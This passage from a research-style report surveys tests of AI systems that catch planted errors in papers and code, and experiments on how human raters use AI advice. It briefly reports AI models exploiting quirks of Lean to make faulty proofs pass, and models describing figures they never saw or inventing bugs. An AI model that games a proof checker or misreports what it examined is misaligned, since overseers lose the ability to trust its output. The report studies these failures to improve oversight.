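Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, after a first set proved too easy. General-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, then reviewed the papers. Another AI model matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked the results.

| System | Run in 2026 | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
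|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March | 36 | 200 |
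| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 |

Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors. The one that caught the most made about 51 comments per paper, and roughly one in seven matched a planted error. Reviewer3 made about 12 per paper, and one in four matched. Litvak did not check whether the remaining comments were false alarms or pointed to real faults already in the papers, so the table doesn't show which system was the most accurate.

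Together the systems caught 93 errors. The seven that none caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of the study's pre-registration, along with a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system pointed out the omission. Human reviewers are also poor at noticing what a paper leaves out.

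### Errors that need an outside source

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical. It combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, runs code to check numbers, and downloads cited papers to see whether they support the claims citing them. The table compares Skepthical with a single call to GPT-5.5, which had much the same instructions but no tools.

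| Type of error | Astrophysics: Skepthical | Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | Machine learning: Skepthical | Machine learning: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| General issues | 82% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| All errors | 71% | 61% | 77% | 81% |

The citation errors misreported what a cited paper had found, for example by changing a probability from 14.3% to 16.5%. GPT-5.5 had to rely on memory and did much better in machine learning than in astrophysics. More of the machine-learning errors were recognizably wrong to anyone who knew the field, and the models also seemed to know that literature better. Skepthical read the cited papers and did about equally well in both fields. But access to sources doesn't ensure that a reviewer will read them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could have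 downloaded the astrophysics papers but never did.

Often nothing else in an AI answer contradicts a wrong date, so a reviewer has to know the right date or look it up. The year of the first heart transplant probably appears many times in a model's training data, but on a more obscure subject the model would have to look the fact up, as a rater would.

Severity mattered less than one might expect. These are the average detection rates in astrophysics for the ten systems that caught more than a handful of errors:

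| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| General issues | 54% | 41% | 69% |

The systems missed three quarters of even the blatant citation errors, which included stating the opposite of what a cited work concluded. In machine learning, they missed about half.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a different weak spot in small edits to formulas and numbers, such as a flipped sign. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The best system, OpenAIReview (from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, not OpenAI) running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors in a set of 24 papers. It caught 85% of flawed experiments and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of the small edits. The test itself may explain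 part of that low rate. When the researchers examined 40 planted errors by hand, they judged only 33 clearly valid, and the doubtful ones were mostly altered numbers and empirical claims.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 contradictions planted in 55 machine-learning manuscripts. For example, one abstract gave a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results gave 2.25. The models caught 12.1% of the contradictions on average, and they caught fewer when they could see the figures than when they had only the text. Half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures the model had never received. The models also gave clearly weak and clearly strong papers almost the same average score, so their overall ratings were no more useful than the errors they listed.

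### The effect of instructions

Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the planted astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Instructions of almost 6,000 words hardly changed GPT-5.5's rate but raised Claude's to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3%.

A 471-word prompt that named four kinds of error to look for gave Claude nearly the same gain as the long instructions. But in astrophysics it raised the share of Claude's complaints that were clearly false from 1% to 19%, compared with 5% for the long instructions. The COBPeer checklist had a similar effect on beginners.

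Instructions can also determine whether a system uses its tools. With the one-sentence request, Claude Code wrote no scripts to check the astrophysics papers and caught 42% of the numerical errors. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and caught 91%. Even a brief instruction can help. When Alharbi told the models to cross-check numbers, figures and text, detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%.

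### False alarms on clean copies

Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review the papers without planted errors, and used AI judges and software to decide which of the clear complaints were false. Skepthical made 106 such complaints about the astrophysics papers, of which three were clearly false, and 99 about the machine-learning papers, of which four were. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions made 69 complaints about the machine-learning papers, of which nine were clearly false, still fewer than one false complaint per paper.

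Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. These figures are less certain than the detection rates because no person checked the verdicts. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical complaints, and it could make the same mistakes as Skepthical.

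*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5, with a second call to the model to remove false alarms. The checker caught 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in five of their own papers. The researchers then reviewed 316 possible errors it had flagged in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%).

Across 2,500 published papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes each. If both rates held for all those papers, the average paper would contain about

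4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 = 6.4

objective mistakes. This is a rough estimate, since natural errors may be harder or easier to catch than planted ones, and most of those confirmed were minor. But it suggests that many of the unmatched comments in Litvak's test could have been correct.

Users of a public version of OpenAIReview complained most often about false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues used an AI judge to classify the 283 comments that users had voted down, and it labeled 109 of them false positives. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these counts do not give a false alarm rate for all comments.

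### Combining several AI reviewers

A second AI system can find errors that the first missed, but running the same system again may not. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no further errors by repeating the runs. Pooling the different models raised the total from 71 to 91, and the two commercial tools added two more errors.

Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview on six models. The best caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and all six together caught 83.3%. If the models had missed errors independently, they would have caught

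1 − 0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670 = 99%.

So AI models, like human raters, tend to miss the same errors. Systems that work differently may have fewer misses in common. In the astrophysics test, Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors and Claude Code caught 27%, and the errors they caught overlapped barely more than expected by chance. Together they would have caught about 60%.

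Combining systems produces a long list of comments. The systems in Litvak's table made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Running the models is cheap, at 30 cents per paper for GPT-5.5, but somebody has to decide which comments are right.

### Why the rates cannot be compared with the reviewers' 29%

Detection rates depend heavily on the test, so GPT-5.5's 71% is not directly comparable to the 29% of major errors that BMJ reviewers found in their first paper. GPT-5, for example, caught 60% of the errors in the test by Bianchi and colleagues but 39.1% in the one by Xi and colleagues, who had removed errors that AI models easily caught. The types of error also differed. The BMJ errors were mostly flaws in the design and reporting of clinical trials, while many of the errors in the AI tests were altered numbers, formulas or sentences. AI models often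 wrote these alterations, which may make them easier for other AI models to notice.

The number of comments allowed matters just as much. Xi and colleagues had each model rank up to ten suspicious passages in each of 713 doctored papers. GPT-5's top ten included the planted error 39.1% of the time, its top three 19.2%, and its first choice only 9.0%. A human reviewer's short report is more comparable to a model's top three or first choice than to the output of a model that makes 51 comments per paper. Human reviewers can also stop once they have found enough to reject a paper, which doesn't apply to a model told to list errors.

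Scoring differs too. Xi and colleagues gave credit for pointing to the right passage, whereas Alharbi also required the review to identify what was wrong with it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted logical error each and counted an error as caught only if the review listed it as a weakness. The best system, built on a small model, caught 27%. Some of the errors counted as missed appeared in its working log but not in its review. Human reviewers may also notice a mistake and not mention it.

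| Test | Papers | Best system | Tested or published | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5.5, long instructions | July 2026 or later | 81% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 72% |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June 2026 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | Skepthical | April 2026 version | 71% |
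| Bianchi and colleagues | AI research | Checker built on GPT-5 | December 2025 | 60% |
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5, ten passages | November 2025 | 39% |
| *ProReviewer* | Research papers | ProReviewer | June 2026 | 27% |
| Alharbi | Machine learning | Pixtral-Large, told to cross-check | 2026 | 25% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, but no planted-error results for them seem to be public yet. There is anecdotal evidence in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026), which describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. In one case, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which is newer than any model in the table, found a faulty proof in a paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written and already had doubts about. Nobody knows how many mistakes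 the AI missed in the other papers.

### When people and models check the same errors

The fairest way to compare people and models is to give them the same planted errors. The first AI checker was right about 73% of Huang and colleagues' hidden claims, compared with 61% for specialists working unaided in their own fields. This is strong evidence that AI can outperform human experts at checking individual claims, although the test was small. In Gertz and colleagues' radiology test, GPT-4 caught planted errors about as often as the radiologists did.

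Nobody seems to have given current AI models and journal reviewers the same manuscripts with planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues came closest, by comparing AI comments with official reviews of 70 real machine-learning papers. On average, people and AI commented on the same seven or so paragraphs per paper. The AI systems commented on another 15 that no human reviewer had mentioned, while people raised nine concerns that the AI systems had not. People wrote 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty and overall approach, and the AI systems wrote most of those about technical details. The comparison had no answer key, so it can't show who was right, but it suggests that AI comments would add to what people notice.

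### Claims that software can check outright

Software can settle a few kinds of claim, most clearly mathematical proofs, without relying on a reader's knowledge or a model's judgment. In a language such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes out every step of a proof, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and what came before.

In October 2026, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

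Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean exposed errors in the published proofs, most of them minor. One was in the proof of a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they had to prove it another way. The theorem is true, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, but its published proof was wrong. So even specialists who depend on a result can miss a gap that becomes obvious once someone has to write out every step.

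Proof checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean, since fixed, that let a bogus proof pass. People also have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove and that the proof does not assume too much. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that every added assumption makes a proof much harder to trust, and that AI models have occasionally exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look sound.

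Very few of the claims in ordinary AI answers can be proved this way. Software can also run a program against its tests, confirm that the units in a formula match, or flag an impossible percentage, such as 18.1% of 200 patients. In the answer about the first heart transplant, it could calculate that 3 December to 21 December is eighteen days, but it could not prove that the operation took place on 3 December 1967, because someone has to find the historical records and decide whether to trust them.

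## Whether people judge better with AI help

An AI reviewer can produce dozens of comments on one text, and the rater still has to decide which are right. People with AI help are often more thorough than people working alone, but they also accept some of the AI's mistakes. In several experiments, they were no more accurate than the AI alone.

### CriticGPT

People found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to list the code's problems.

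Contractors created most of the training data by planting subtle bugs in the code and describing each one as if they had just found it in a review. One planted bug replaced several separate empty lists with several references to a single list, so a change to one would change them all. OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find for AI models as well as for people. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

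Other contractors, the experienced Python programmers mentioned earlier, had no help when they reviewed code with planted bugs. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than they did. The paper charts the catch rates but does not give the numbers. Contractors who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

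McAleese and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to people writing shorter reviews, then to missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and lastly to some bugs being very hard to spot. As with journal reviewers, the contractors may have noticed some problems they did not write down.

To test people and the model together, OpenAI gave contractors a form prefilled with CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often deleted comments but added new ones less often. The resulting critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. The contractors mainly improved on CriticGPT by removing false alarms. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided people.

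For natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught, other contractors compared critiques with those written by unaided people. They preferred critiques written by people with CriticGPT's help 60% of the time and CriticGPT's own critiques 63% of the time, so adding a person brought no clear gain on this measure. People also did not remove every false alarm. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems that the model had invented.

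### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

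The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it reported problems in half of the "flawless" answers, the critiques would have lowered the ratings of 12% of them. If it reported problems in a quarter, the figure would be 6%, no higher than for a second rating without critiques. Even then, the critiques would save a lot of work, since people would find a serious problem in about one of every four answers they reviewed instead of one in 17.

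The re-check had no answer key either. People may have marked down some good answers because of a critique, and some of the 76% of critiques they dismissed may have been right.

### More bugs found, but no better choices

OpenAI assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better labels. It tested this on difficult programming-competition problems, where software could check which solutions worked. Contractors saw one working and one faulty solution, each with an AI critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running code. The critiques made no significant difference to how often they picked correctly.

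McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic was too weak for these problems. ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a working solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the fault. Raters most need help with the hardest answers, but a critic that often fails on those answers helps least with them.

CriticGPT itself was not suitable for practical use, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. OpenAI's later code reviewer can read the whole project and run the code. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They give a formula for the value of showing someone a comment:

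value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose correcting a label is worth $10, checking a comment costs $1 of a rater's time, and a false comment does $3 of further harm by misleading some raters. A comment is worth showing only if it has at least a 31% chance of being right. If a corrected label is worth $20, the minimum falls to 17%.

Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the newer reviewer's comments. This measures usefulness rather than correctness, because people can act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

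### Advice from a model that is usually right

A rater who knows that an AI model is usually right has good reason to trust it, which makes its occasional mistakes harder to catch. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this problem.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. They could not use the web. They knew the model was usually right. When given only the question, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

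Before questioning the model, half the participants also read an argument it had written for each of the two answers. The arguments were meant to make them consider that the model's preferred answer could be wrong.

Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference in improvement was not significant. The arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

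Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly. To reach 71% overall, they must have answered about 82% of the other questions correctly. So they corrected 72 of the model's wrong answers but gave wrong answers to about 100 questions that the model got right.

In 40 of the 72 successful cases, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Neither route would help against a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer with consistent reasons.

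The second experiment gave people much more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each over several weeks. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written, which they could research to check its answer.

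The group given a list of suggested questions scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so a better list might have worked. The roughly 5,100 answers were no more accurate than GPT-4's own, and they cost $17.50 each, or about $89,000 in total, before bonuses.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for every right answer did not prevent this.

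Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant might confirm one claim in GPT-4's reasoning and take that as support for its conclusion. This is plausible, but the questions were hard, and some web pages may have misled people regardless of what they already believed. Testing whether confirmation bias caused the rise would require a randomly chosen group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

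Ten other people worked without AI, but the researchers recruited them separately. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. With a group this small, those two may just have been unusually good at research, but it is also possible that AI advice holds the best raters back.

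### Why an earlier experiment looked better

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. They suggested that this was partly because people cross-examined the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. They suggest that many participants answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

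This strategy works when people know things that the model does not. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers for certain and accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the person scores

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76%,

six points more than the model. If the model is right 95% of the time, the person scores 96%, a gain of only one point. In neither case has the person become any better at recognising a wrong answer.

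The reanalysis does not prove that cross-examination failed. People probably asked more follow-up questions on hard questions, which they would have gotten wrong more often anyway. The strategy also does not explain why people outperformed the model on the experiment's other task, reading comprehension. But it is a good reason not to expect the 2022 result to hold for models that know far more than their raters.

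### Evidence, explanations and verdicts

AI help can include the sources a model found, its reasoning, its verdict, or its confidence in the verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared combinations of these. Crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024 were accurate. The correct labels came from the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers.

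The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations as evidence, explained whether the evidence supported each claim, and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues could hide any of these parts from the workers. They assigned about 72 workers to each of ten groups, one of which got no help.

The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdict was right for only 60.5% of them.

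| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and evidence | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the assistant's own accuracy.

Workers who saw the assistant's verdict and reasoning did best when the assistant was right, but much worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's confidence did not prevent this, even when the stated confidence was low. Showing only the verdict and confidence also led workers to make mistakes. Showing only the evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

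Search results without selected quotations made no difference. Neither did a "debate", in which workers saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The debate contained twice as much text as any other form of help, and workers may have ignored it. Recchia and colleagues found that opposing arguments helped when the model was wrong, but their participants spent about seven minutes on each question.

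The overall gain from evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Evidence was the only one of nine forms of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be roughly a 19% chance that at least one would produce a difference this large.

The gain also disappeared when Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more experienced workers. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74%, and evidence no longer helped. Showing workers everything, including the verdict and the confidence, lowered accuracy to 70%.

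Even when workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided workers on sentences the assistant had misjudged.

### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues also tried letting the AI judge some sentences alone and giving people the rest. They had the AI check each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of usable checks that gave the same verdict. If that share was above 62%, they accepted the verdict. Otherwise, people decided by majority vote. This left people with 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or about 15%.

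| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people judging the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw evidence judging the 280 | 91.3% |
| AI, with practised unaided people judging the 280 | 90.3% |
| AI, with practised people who saw evidence judging the 280 | 90.5% |

Dividing the work helped because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. In the first round, people judged about 71% of these 280 sentences correctly, and the AI about 60.5%. Across the full set, though, people alone were less accurate than the AI.

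Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice rather than from seeing evidence. The group with evidence worked later than the unaided group and included people who had taken part in earlier rounds. When both groups had practice, evidence added only 0.2 points. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the benefit of dividing the work looks slightly larger than it would be on new sentences.

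The AI's mistakes were not all among the sentences it was unsure about. It misjudged about 236 sentences in total, of which 111 were among the 280 that went to people. The other 125 were among those it settled alone. Even if people had judged all 280 correctly, overall accuracy could not have exceeded

(1,918 − 125) / 1,918 = 93.5%.

Repeating a check 50 times reveals mistakes that the AI makes only sometimes. If it gives the same wrong verdict every time, its confidence will be 100%. A developer who uses this confidence to divide work between the AI and people should also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts, without seeing those verdicts first.

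The threshold has to change when the AI or the raters change. People may do better than the AI on fewer sentences as it becomes more accurate, and on more as they gain practice. To set the threshold, a developer needs answers with known labels that the raters and the AI have judged separately.

### How a wrong verdict becomes a wrong label

Over-reliance means raters follow wrong advice on answers they would have judged better alone. Even careful raters can do this. Suppose the AI assistant checks the claim that the first human heart transplant took place in December 1968 and wrongly calls it "supported", citing a genuine page about heart transplants that Christiaan Barnard performed in Cape Town in 1968.

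The rater has seen the assistant get the last twenty answers right, so they have good reason to believe it. They open the page and see that the surgeon, the city and the year all match, although the page describes a later operation than the first transplant. They may then look up Louis Washkansky and confirm that he lived for eighteen days. Each successful check makes the rater more confident in the whole answer, but none establishes the date of the first transplant.

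The rater then marks the answer as accurate. The label looks to the developer like independent confirmation of the assistant's verdict, but the rater might have searched for the date of the first transplant without it. Other raters who see the same page are likely to make the same mistake, so a majority vote will not remove it.

A common remedy is to have raters record their own judgment before they see the AI's, which reduced over-reliance in earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, however, participants gave an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer and still became more confident in wrong answers later. They made that estimate before doing any research, so they had little reason to defend it. Having raters do their own search first might work better.

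Raters can also trust an assistant too little. Workers in the Google DeepMind experiments misjudged 14% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, even though they could see its evidence, reasoning and verdict.

### Testing raters with planted wrong advice

To test whether raters rely too much on the assistant, a developer has to give them some advice that is known to be wrong and compare them with raters who judge the same answers without advice. Agreement with the assistant doesn't show over-reliance by itself, because raters should agree with it when it is right.

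The test needs four kinds of item:

| Answer | Assistant's advice | What a wrong label suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a planted error | Points out the error | The rater ignored good advice |
| Contains a planted error | Reports no problem | The rater may have trusted false reassurance |
| Correct | Describes an invented error | The rater may have believed a false alarm |
| Correct | Reports no problem | The rater raised a false alarm of their own |

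A rater who makes a mistake on one item with AI help might have made it alone, so over-reliance is measured as the difference between raters with and without that help. If unaided raters catch 29% of the planted errors and raters who read "no problem found" catch 12% of the same errors, the false reassurance has lowered detection by 17 percentage points.

Help can still be worthwhile when this happens. Suppose that the assistant finds 70% of errors, and raters accept 90% of the errors it points out but catch only 12% of those it misses. Their overall detection rate is

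0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.12 = 67%,

more than twice the unaided rate. But of the errors that still get through, about four fifths are ones that the assistant missed, so training on these labels would do little to discourage them.

The calculation should also include errors that the assistant invents. If it invents an error in 10% of correct answers and raters believe it 40% of the time, their overall false alarm rate rises to 8.5%, assuming it stays at the usual 5% on the other correct answers. If 10% of all answers contain errors, 3.9% of the answers that raters approve would be wrong, compared with 7.7% without help.

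Wrong advice used to test raters should be as convincing as the assistant's usual output. The best source is the assistant's own mistakes when reviewing answers whose errors are already known. If there are too few, a model can write a false explanation, and someone who knows the subject can check that it is wrong but plausible. Wrong advice should also be about as common in the test as in normal work, because raters who often see bad advice will learn to distrust all the assistant's advice.

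This makes the test fairly long. Suppose each group has 30 raters, and each rater judges five answers for which the advice is wrong. If 60% of unaided judgments and 40% of aided ones are correct, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about ±13 points, again assuming a correlation of 0.1 between one rater's judgments. If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, each rater has to judge 50 answers to see five with wrong advice. The developer should keep the labels for these items out of the training data.

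### When a person adds accuracy to a stronger checker

A person who reviews an AI checker's verdicts improves them only by correcting more mistakes than they introduce. Let a be the checker's accuracy, c the share of its wrong verdicts that the person corrects, and h the share of its right verdicts that the person replaces with a wrong one. Their joint accuracy is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than a only if (1 − a)c is greater than ah.

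The table applies this to three experiments, including the first audit in which Huang and colleagues' specialists reviewed an AI checker's evidence. In some of the experiments, people never saw the AI's verdict, so c is the share of cases in which the person was right when the AI was wrong, and h is the share in which the person was wrong when the AI was right.

| People and help | AI alone (a) | Right when the AI was wrong (c) | Wrong when the AI was right (h) | Person with help |
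|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people questioning GPT-3.5 | 75% | 38% | 18% | 71% |
| Crowd workers with evidence, low-confidence sentences | 60.5% | 64% | 21% | 73% |
| Crowd workers with evidence, reasoning and verdict, same sentences | 60.5% | 45% | 14% | 70% |
| Specialists auditing a checker | 73% | 49% | 8% | 80% |

The specialists corrected only about half of the checker's mistakes but rarely overturned a correct verdict. The lay people corrected fewer mistakes and overturned correct verdicts at more than twice the rate, so they lowered accuracy even though GPT-3.5 was wrong a quarter of the time.

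A more accurate checker leaves less room for improvement. If the specialists kept correcting its mistakes and overturning its right verdicts at the same rates, they would stop adding accuracy once the checker was right about 86% of the time. With a checker that was right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy to about 90%. Someone who corrected half of that checker's mistakes could overturn at most about 2.6% of its right verdicts without lowering accuracy.

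A wider review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern in 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the people were better judges than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

A developer can lower h by letting raters overturn a verdict only when they can cite a source that contradicts it. This rule would also stop them from correcting some real mistakes, so it makes most sense when the checker is already very accurate. The other option is to send raters only the answers they are likely to judge better than the checker, because its confidence is low or because they know the subject unusually well.

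The experiments with lay people used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Newer checkers probably leave fewer mistakes to correct, and the remaining ones may be harder for a non-expert to recognise. c and h therefore need measuring again whenever the checker changes.
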